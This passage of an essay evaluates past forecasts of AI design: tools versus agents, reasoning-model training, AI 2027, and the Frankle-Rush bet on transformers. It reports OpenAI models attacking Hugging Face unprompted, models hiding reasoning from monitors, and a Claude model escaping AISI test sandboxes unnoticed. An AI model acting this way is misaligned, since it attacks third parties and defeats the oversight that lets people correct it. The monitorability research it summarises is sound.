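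Repeated success is harder to explain by luck. In this example, the chance that at least one of the ten laboratories guesses correctly twice in a row is about 34 per cent, and three times in a row about 8 per cent. Suppose instead that one laboratory in five has real insight and chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time, while the others still have a 20 per cent chance. The probability that a particular laboratory has insight is then 43 per cent after one success, 69 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three.

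This calculation treats each success as independent, but OpenAI's successes were not. GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all depended on the same trend, so anyone who bet that it would continue was likely to win several times or not at all. The three successes are stronger evidence of foresight than one lucky guess, but weaker than three separate correct forecasts. Sutskever's dated predictions were separate, and most of them failed.

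A record of someone's reasons shows whether they were right for the reason they gave. OpenAI passes this test on computing power, because Sutskever explained in 2017 why larger experiments would matter, and they did produce better models. The emails give no reason to expect either language or the transformer to be the main route to general AI, so OpenAI fails the test on both. Legg passes on timing, because he based his date largely on trends in computing and has kept to it, but he expected the wrong methods.

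Branwen judged in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about the route, because he was too enthusiastic about neuroscience. "Everyone" is too strong, since Branwen himself thought Moravec had done fairly well. Legg also stands out partly because he is the most successful of many forecasters, so the selection problem applies to him too. Still, the judgement fits the laboratories well, because hardly anyone predicted both the timing and the design accurately.

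The best evidence that OpenAI had real insight is that it increased its bet before its rivals did. GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest comparable language model then announced, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. Training it cost an estimated $5 million, which Google could easily have afforded and which was less than half of what Sutskever had been willing to spend on graphics processors in 2017. Rivals passed up a cheap opportunity, which suggests that they expected less from it. Branwen attributed their hesitation to a lack of conviction.

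Part of OpenAI's boldness came from its position. It had far fewer staff and less money than DeepMind, so it had little chance of winning by the same methods, and a different approach was worth trying even at modest odds. Amodei's estimate of 50 per cent would have been more than enough to justify the attempt. A laboratory can make an excellent bet while thinking it quite likely to fail. OpenAI deserves credit for judging the odds better than its rivals, but it did not know that the approach would work.

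Sutskever and Amodei were on the same side of that bet but have since drawn different conclusions. Sutskever now expects a new age of research and has founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Three months after that interview, Amodei said he still held the hypothesis he had written down at OpenAI and had seen very little that contradicted it.

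## Forecasts of language agents and reasoning models

GPT-3 produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Developers have since trained language models to work through a problem at length before answering, and have let them act on computers without asking a person to approve each step. Neither change required a new architecture, so a forecaster could predict both without knowing about the transformer.

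### The dispute over tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In his definitions, which *Tools versus agents* quotes, both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. A tool asked how to prevent human suffering might list "kill everyone" alongside "cure all diseases", and the user could choose the second.

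*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them. He thought such a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He granted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but thought this would mean knowingly ignoring the conventional wisdom that a computer should not act in the world until people are sure it is safe.

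According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously the way people should or would develop AGI. A later post, *Tools want to become agents*, added that the AI itself may be a user's most effective resource, so the best plan a tool can suggest may be to let the AI act.

Gwern Branwen gave two broader reasons to expect AI agents in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. First, businesses would gain by removing the person who has to read and approve every step, because that person slows the work down. Second, a system that chooses what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data, so agents should be more intelligent as well as more useful.

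Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a third forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that earlier studies had imagined superintelligence as the mind of a utility maximiser. He expected companies to develop a growing range of AI services, each for a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. Some services would do AI research, so progress could accelerate without any single system rewriting itself. Companies would also sell agents, but as one kind of product among many.

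| Forecast | Chatbots of 2023 | Agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools by default | Right about how people used them, wrong about the mechanism | Wrong |
| Branwen: tools become agents | Not yet true | Right about the direction and the commercial motive, half right about learning |
| Drexler: many bounded services | Half right: bounded requests, but one general model | Half right: bounded jobs, but one general model still does most of them |

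For users, ChatGPT in early 2023 was close to Karnofsky's tool, because it displayed an answer and stopped. But it did not choose the answer by maximising a quantity P, and its stated reasons could be made up. That spring, programmers ran GPT-4 in a loop with instructions to pursue a goal, and it often got stuck or wandered off the task.

By 2026, people no longer pictured AI as a tool by default. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redraw a portrait in a browser version of Paint, which it did by moving the mouse pointer. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. The weakest part of Karnofsky's forecast was his expectation that companies would be cautious, since they let computers act before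 being sure it was safe.

Branwen's argument about learning has held up less well than his argument about money. The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that most of a model's intelligence still comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, and that the agent is a thinner layer on top. This fairly describes how developers trained the systems of 2023, though reinforcement learning has since made the layer thicker. Branwen later offered another explanation, that language models learn agency from text because the people who wrote it were agents. He pointed out that somebody connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release to programmers in June 2020.

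All three forecasters treated tools and agents as separate designs, but the same language model can be either, depending mostly on the software around it. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon, though how well the agent works depends on the model.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Agents became much more reliable once developers had learned to train reasoning models. They start with a pre-trained language model and usually fine-tune it on long worked solutions. They then apply reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can verify, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes. The second stage repeats four steps:

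1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests.
2. Let the model write several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. Score each attempt, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Adjust the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

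The Chinese company DeepSeek used this recipe for its R1 model in January 2025. Its method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces every token in the right attempts, including the false starts. Over many problems, though, it most reinforces habits that tend to come before right answers, such as checking its work, without anyone having to grade the individual steps.

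If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Karpathy's web-page agent had a similar problem because it had no pre-training to help it get its first successes.

DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek's paper reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable solutions first, and added a reward for keeping to one language, although this reward made the model slightly less accurate. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same contest, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's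 o1.

The starting model mattered a great deal. R1 was built on a model with 671 billion weights. A model with 32 billion scored only 47.0 per cent after DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when trained to copy R1's solutions instead.

### The parts were public by 2022

Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google introduced "scratchpads" in November 2021. They trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of long additions and of computer programs, and the models made fewer mistakes. In 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google showed that a large model could do this without extra training when given eight worked examples in the prompt, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. It helped small models little or not at all, but it raised the score of Google's PaLM on school word problems from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent.

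STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in March 2022, combined nearly all the parts of a reasoning model. A model with 6 billion weights wrote out steps for each problem, and the researchers trained it on the steps that led to the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for steps that would lead there. On a test of common sense it scored 72.5 per cent, almost the same as a model thirty times as large that had been trained to answer directly. On word problems it scored only 10.7 per cent, though this was nearly twice the same small model's score without the steps.

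An observer in 2022 therefore knew the method, but a score of 10.7 per cent was only modest evidence that it would matter. Companies don't usually reorganise their research around a result that weak. The method still needed a much stronger starting model and far more reinforcement learning, and only large laboratories could afford to try both.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a project called RLSlow produced the first results in mid-2023 that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. OpenAI made the result public in September 2024, when it announced that o1 solved 74 per cent of the AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its ordinary model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Christiano had expected in 2016 that developers would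 rely on reinforcement learning, and eight years later they did, although they applied it after a training stage he had not mentioned.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, three months before the scratchpad paper. He described each year from 2022 to 2026, so most of his claims have dates. He used "bureaucracy" to mean a system in which many calls to a language model pass text to one another.

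| Year | Forecast about design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers fine-tune large transformers to answer questions and chat | Right: ChatGPT appeared that November |
| 2022 | The leading models also learn from images and video | About a year early for chatbots |
| 2022 | Programmers build the first bureaucracies, which are not very useful yet | Right |
| 2023 | The largest models have about half a trillion weights and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Roughly right |
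| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones | Mostly right |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models run for longer before they answer | Right |
| 2025 | They train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning | Half right: they mostly trained one model to write one long chain |
| 2025 | AI first matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Late: Meta's Cicero was among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
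| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | Their ability to act comes from training on games | Mostly wrong |

The row on running for longer is the most impressive, because it describes the main change in the design of frontier systems between 2023 and 2025, and hardly anyone else had written down a dated forecast of it. Kokotajlo did have a clue, since people playing with GPT-3 in 2020 had noticed that it did arithmetic better when they made it explain each step.

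He made the same mistake about games that OpenAI's founders and DeepMind had made. He expected developers to get agency from game-playing programs and knowledge from pre-trained transformers, and then to combine the two. Developers did combine reinforcement learning with pre-trained transformers, but they trained them mostly on mathematics, code and ordinary software. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would make sense if its models were learning to use desktop programs.

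In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that the 2021 scenario "got many things wrong" but was surprisingly successful overall, crediting it with predicting chain-of-thought and the extra computation that models now use while answering. Kokotajlo was assessing his own forecast, and "bureaucracies" is vague enough to cover several outcomes. The scenario is still better evidence of foresight than a good remark in a long essay, because he made many claims at once and readers can count the misses. About two thirds of his claims about design were right or nearly right. Few of his peers attempted anything so specific, so it is hard to say how much better he did than they would have.

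### Reasoning that nobody can read

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company. Its early chapters describe agents that order food and edit spreadsheets but remain unreliable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged this description largely correct. Measured progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July 2026. They also estimated that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, so the shift away from sheer size had continued.

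The story's more original forecast of design is that in March 2027 the company's models stop reasoning only in words and start passing themselves long lists of numbers, known as "neuralese". A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a list of 10,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 160,000 bits. Models that reason this way might be more capable, but people could no longer read their reasoning.

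Kokotajlo and colleagues also explained that no frontier developer had done it yet because training would be slow, for the same reason as with recurrent networks. They expected the gains to outweigh the slowdown by 2027, as developers spent a larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write one token at a time anyway.

The first sign of such a change came in September 2026, six months before the story's date. As OpenAI prepared to release Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used "recurrent depth". A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs data through some of its layers more than once. If a network has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times, each token passes through 100 layers of computation. This allows the network to do more of its reasoning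 before it outputs any text.

OpenAI disputed the alarm that followed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that the model loops. Such looping is a smaller step than the one in *AI 2027*, because it deepens the computation for each token, whereas neuralese lets a model carry its reasoning from one token to the next indefinitely without writing it out. The forecast has therefore not come true, but it isn't due until spring.

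Models have nevertheless become much better at solving problems without visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

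Extra depth is probably not the whole explanation. Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, but the difficulty of the problems, measured in a student's minutes, rose almost sevenfold. The comparison is rough because those minutes don't correspond to layers in a network. OpenAI's own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It found that a model reasons better without writing when pre-training has made it better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can separately make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

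Pachocki had said in September that monitoring might get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. The study mostly supports him, although it does not rule out architecture as a partial cause. It also suggests that *AI 2027* was right about the problem but only partly right about its cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought developers would become less able to monitor a model's reasoning when they chose a new design. Some of the loss has come from ordinary improvements to the existing design, which are harder for a company to avoid because it would have to stop making its models better at predicting text.

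Monitors can still learn a lot from a model's written reasoning. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The danger is clearer when a monitor cannot read the reasoning. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do), a monitor saw only the model's actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of the runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, or about 16 per cent of all runs, while earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent of their attempts.

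### How much warning there was

STaR gave outsiders about two and a half years' warning of o1. Once o1 was public, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models within about seven months. Anyone who waited for a convincing public demonstration therefore had less than a year to prepare before the design became standard. OpenAI's staff had a head start of more than a year.

A few safety researchers began preparing for models that reason in text well before o1 was released. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed that people could oversee language models by reading their written reasoning, provided developers did nothing that would hide the real reasoning. By July 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic were testing whether a model's answer really depended on its written reasoning by cutting that reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. This work was ready when reasoning models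 arrived. It required only the guess that models would keep thinking in text, not knowledge of how o1 would be trained.

The idea is older than language models. In a discussion with Karnofsky, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn wanted "tripwires", mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from what people expected. He admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how long it would be before they might be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). The monitors that now read a model's reasoning are a kind of tripwire. Nobody in 2011 had grounds to expect that the warning signs would be in plain English, so Karnofsky's doubt was reasonable, and a tripwire built that year would probably have been useless.

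The warning about unreadable reasoning was more explicit. In July 2025, 14 months before Astra, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Its authors came from several rival laboratories and included Pachocki. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), they also wanted developers to measure and report how well people could monitor each model, and the European Union's code of practice turned this into a report to its AI Office. OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the next company, which might copy the technique without the limit.

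## Wagers on whether the transformer will last

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that the transformer would still be the leading architecture on 1 January 2027. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the prediction site Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" has the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on that date. Although "Transformer-like" is imprecise, few forecasts about architecture have a date, a named person on each side and a stated condition for winning, as this one does.

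### Why Frankle and Rush took their sides

Rush explained his reasons that October in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022). He was interested in S4, a new design that worked very differently from a transformer and was doing well on some tasks. He also wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. While preparing a talk on five years of changes to transformers, he had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. Code from 2017 was still roughly up to date, and he wondered whether it would stay so for another five years.

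Rush nevertheless expected to lose the bet. A company that trains a very large model has to collect the chips and build the software years ahead, so it avoids major changes even if a better design exists. Chip makers then adapt their hardware to transformers, which makes alternatives harder to try. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

Frankle thought the original design had hit a "sweet spot", according to a summary of one of his interviews on TubeGraph. Researchers had proposed many small changes to BERT, but the models people later trained largely kept the 2017 transformer design, using only its decoder and marking word positions differently.

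A crude rule of thumb shows that the bet was not obviously safe. If all you know about a design is its age, a, you can assume that you are seeing it at a random point in its period of dominance, so the chance that it lasts another t years is a / (a + t). In October 2022 the transformer was 5.3 years old and the bet had 4.25 years to run, which gives about 55 per cent. Anyone much more confident than that needed a reason, and the cost of switching to another architecture was a good one.

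### The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland asked whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on the same date. In September 2024 the combined forecast of 13 people was 72 per cent. By early 2025 it had risen to 90 per cent, with most of the 16 forecasters between 80 and 96.5 per cent. By autumn 2025 it was 98 per cent, with 19 forecasters.

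Part of this rise came simply from the approaching deadline, since a rival had less time left in which to appear. Suppose the risk is the same every month. A 72 per cent chance of lasting 27 months then becomes

0.72^(15/27) ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent, when 15 months remain. The forecast was well above that, so the forecasters had also become more confident in the transformer. With so few of them, though, two or three newcomers could have moved the figure.

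Traders on Manifold, who use play money, had more doubts. They put the transformer's chances at 56 per cent in August 2025 and at only 64 per cent by April 2026. At that price, a trader who was sure of the outcome could have made a profit of 56 per cent in about nine months. One trader stopped betting against the transformer, reasoning that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

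I would trust Metaculus more than Manifold here. About 130 people had traded on Manifold, but play money gives them little reason to correct a wrong price. They also complained that the rules were vague, and they might have feared an odd ruling on a mixed design.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

The transformer's rivals are designed to avoid the memory and computation that attention needs on long texts. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 320 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a million tokens, which is more than most hardware can hold. Dubach also cites a proof that the computation must grow with the square of the text's length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. Engineers can make attention faster, but they can't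 remove this growth without replacing attention with a different calculation.

People have known about the problem for years. Gwern Branwen keeps a long list of attempted solutions, one group of which gives the model a compressed summary of what it has read. State-space models, the family to which S4 belongs, do this with two equations, which Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* writes as

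hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Here xₜ is the new token, hₜ is the memory and yₜ is the output. A controls how much of the old memory the model keeps, B controls what it adds to the memory, and C controls what it reads out.

This is a recurrent network, but its update uses only multiplication and addition. That removes the LSTM's worst handicap, because a chip can merge two steps into one:

h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

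It can then merge pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, finishing 512 steps in nine rounds. S4 uses the same matrices for every token. Later versions, such as Mamba (2023), adjust them to each token, so the model can learn to retain a name and discard a comma.

Linear attention reaches nearly the same result by modifying standard attention. It keeps the queries, keys and values but drops the softmax, so it can add each key-value pair to a single matrix W and then discard the pair. This is essentially what Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks did in 1991.

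The savings depend on the length of the text. Suppose each key and value has 128 numbers. For a text of n tokens, one attention head needs about 128 × n² multiplications to compare the tokens and blend their values. Linear attention needs about 2 × 128² × n.

| Length of text | Attention: multiplications | Linear attention: multiplications | Attention: numbers stored | Linear attention: numbers stored |
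|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 128 million | 33 million | 256,000 | 16,384 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 128 trillion | 33 billion | 256 million | 16,384 |

Attention takes about four times as much computation at the shorter length and about 3,900 times as much at the longer one. At 1,000 tokens the difference hardly matters, because the rest of the network uses most of the computation and needs the same amount in either design.

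A serious drawback of the fixed memory is that the model loses details, such as a phone number it read 50 pages earlier. This happens because a matrix for keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 values without interference, and a page of text has several times as many tokens.

Newer designs use the space better. Suppose the matrix holds the value 5 under some key of length 1, and the model now wants to store 8 there. Plain linear attention adds the two, so a later query returns 13. The "delta rule" first looks up what is stored under the key and adds only the difference:

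W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

It adds 3, and the query returns 8. Kimi Delta Attention, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains in detail, uses this rule and also lets old entries fade.

### The hybrids of 2026

A hybrid model does most of its processing in layers that need less computation and a fixed amount of memory, and keeps some attention layers to look up exact details. In October 2025 Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues surveyed hybrids and other alternatives, and asked whether models built purely on attention might soon lose their dominance. Such models remained dominant the next month, when Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were still transformers built on versions of the original attention.

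That changed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and can take in a million tokens at once. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 full attention layers.

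Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 linear layers but changes the other 24. In each of those, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to them. At the end of a million-token text, that is about 0.2 per cent of the positions K3 would have attended to. The unselected tokens remain available for selection at the next step.

K3 also has no word position markings, which the 2017 transformer needed because attention ignores order. A layer that reads tokens in sequence gets information about their order without such markings. Raschka knows of no earlier model near the frontier that left position markings out of every layer.

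K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It scored 337 on an index of many tests, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before. About three quarters of K3.1 Pro's layers use linear attention, so a model with this design can come within about three months of the frontier. The remaining gap may be due more to money and data than to the design.

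Other developers have made different choices:

- Upstage's Solar Open 2 has the same three-to-one mixture as K3, and GLM-5.3-Flash also combines Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary and sparse attention.
- Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 uses attention in all 48 layers, but 36 of them look only at nearby tokens, as Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes.
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5 continued the company's use of hybrids in February 2026, while MiniMax's M2.5 kept plain attention. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covers both.

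Hybrids are now a normal choice, but developers have not settled on one design. The changes are mostly meant to make models cheaper to run. Moonshot says that K3's architecture gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026). That figure is for all of K3's changes combined, so we can't tell from it how much the linear layers contribute.

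Recurrent designs without attention have done well mainly where efficiency matters most. Latent Space (2024) reports that one of them, RWKV, shipped to 1.5 billion Windows computers to save energy. Such wide deployment doesn't help Rush, because the bet is about the best results.

### Text diffusion

An ordinary language model produces one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. In one common form of text diffusion, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and predicts the rest again. If it fills in 20 tokens per round, it can write 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds instead of 1,000 steps. Each round takes more computation than a one-token step because the model has to process the whole passage again, and tokens predicted at the same time may not fit together.

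Diffusion models usually make their guesses with a transformer, so diffusion changes the training objective and the method of writing more than the architecture. In 2022, Potts asked Rush whether diffusion would count as a new design. Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

### What counts as a transformer

Everyone agrees that the leading models still use attention, but it is unclear how much else a model can contain before it stops being "Transformer-like". One trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, and reported that Rush said they count if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, but only a fellow trader replied.

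Kimi K3.1 Pro gets different answers under different definitions:

| Definition of a transformer | Does K3.1 Pro qualify? |
|---|---|
| It has some layers with softmax attention | Yes, 24 of 93 |
| Most mixing of information between tokens happens through attention, including linear attention | Yes |
| Most of that mixing happens through softmax attention | Probably not |
| It is not a major fusion of a transformer with other components | Arguably not |

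The second definition comes from the Manifold market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* and the fourth from *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, also on Manifold, where text diffusion also counts as new. Traders on another Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, asked whether Mamba is a transformer.

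The second definition includes linear attention but excludes state-space models, although the two are close relatives. If the matrix in linear attention fades by a factor a at each step, its equations are

W ← aW + vkᵀ

output = Wq

These have the same form as the state-space equations. The factor a acts as A does, the key determines where to write, as B does, and the query reads the memory, as C does. Two models with nearly the same arithmetic could therefore be classified differently because their designers started from different traditions.

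Whether hybrids count as "Transformer-like" can affect a forecast more than knowledge of the technology does. A forecaster in 2022 might have given a 60 per cent chance that the best models of 2027 would use attention alone, 35 per cent that they would be hybrids and 5 per cent that they would have no attention. The forecast for "Transformer-like" would then be 95 per cent if hybrids count and 60 per cent if they don't.

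Forecasters seem to have paid little attention to this difference in wording. In September 2024 Metaculus had a second question, on whether "transformer derived" architectures would still lead in December 2025, and the forecast was 85 per cent. If the risk of the transformer being displaced is constant over time, the 72 per cent forecast for January 2027 already implies about 83 per cent for December 2025. The looser wording therefore raised the forecast by only about two percentage points, although it should have made a yes noticeably more likely.

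The best models are also proprietary, and their developers publish little about their designs. OpenAI's Astra reportedly loops through some of its layers, but it would still be a transformer under most definitions. If Claude Fable 5.2 were a hybrid like K3, outsiders might not know. Frankle and Rush may have to guess the answer to the strict version of their question.

On the ordinary reading, Frankle has nearly won. If hybrids count, he would win under two of the three possibilities in the 2022 example, attention alone and a hybrid. His reason has held up less well than his conclusion, because many changes to the original design have lasted. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls Meta's early Llama models as a clean stack of identical modules, and lists compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention among the variants now in use. Rush is about to lose, but he predicted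 why. Relatives of the design that interested him now make up most of the layers in the best open-weight model.

Some of the transformer's inventors are also looking beyond it. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. The article cites a Google DeepMind paper which argues that transformers are bad at keeping track of changing situations, and that their written reasoning is more like rereading old notes than updating a memory. This weakness is a reason to want a better design, but it does not show that one is close.

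### Older forecasts in the light of the bet

The hybrids also make some earlier predictions look better. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected recurrent networks with selective attention, and by 2020 they appeared to have been wrong about recurrence. But in K3.1 Pro, 69 layers carry a memory forward from token to token and 24 attend to selected positions, which is rather close to what they described. They deserve only partial credit, because they had LSTMs in mind and nobody in 2015 was training recurrent language models with today's linear updates.

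Whether Christiano's forecast of prosaic AGI counts as correct depends much less on when it is judged, because a hybrid architecture fits it as well as a transformer does. This makes the forecast less likely to be wrong, but less useful to anyone who needs to know what the layers will look like.

Rush's memory of 2017 is evidence of how much anyone could have known at the start. He was working on an open-source translation system at the time. He also wrote a widely read guide to the transformer, so few outsiders understood it better. He told Potts that it was immediately obvious the transformer was useful for translation, but that he didn't think he could have foreseen its importance in the rest of machine learning.

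## What has and has not changed since 2012

Whether the transformer has lasted depends on how closely you look at its layers, and how much deep learning has changed since AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 also depends on the level of detail. Comparing AlexNet part by part with a leading model of 2026 makes the question more precise. Kimi K3 suits this comparison because Moonshot's model card lists its parts, while the developers of the few stronger models publish little about theirs.

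| Part | AlexNet (2012) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Gradient descent, with slopes from backpropagation | The same | Unchanged |
| Rule for each step | Adds nine tenths of the previous step | Per-Head Muon, which balances the update across a whole matrix of weights | Modified |
| Hardware operation | Multiplying and adding arrays of numbers on two graphics processors | The same, on far more chips and partly with less precise numbers | Unchanged |
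| Training objective | −log p for the right label | −log p for the next token, then rewards | Modified |
| Source of data | 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled | Text and images, then practice at tasks | Replaced |
| Core layer | Convolution | Linear attention (69 layers) and full attention (24) | Replaced |
| Path between layers | Each layer sees only the output of the one before | Layers can also draw on the outputs of much earlier ones | Modified |
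| Size | 60 million weights in 8 layers | 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers | Modified |
| Surrounding system | A program that lists the likeliest labels | Software that lets the model use tools and act | Replaced |

The training objective has changed less than it seems, and anyone who understood how AlexNet learned would recognise the first stage of K3's training. AlexNet's last layer gave a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and K3's gives one to each of about 160,000 tokens. Before training, each network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so its error starts at about log 1,000 = 6.9 for AlexNet and log 160,000 = 12.0 for K3.

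The source of the right answers has changed far more, because in text, the next token is itself the right answer. NVIDIA, which hosts K3 for its customers, lists the amount and origin of the model's training data as undisclosed. K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That is about 13 million times as many right answers as AlexNet had labels. Moonshot then generated artificial examples of agents at work and used reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

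The core layer has also changed, from convolution to attention. A trained convolution applies the same small filters to every picture, while an attention layer computes which tokens to combine based on the text it is given. K3 has about 47,000 times as many weights as AlexNet, but uses only about 1,700 times as many for each token.

### Karpathy's 1989 network

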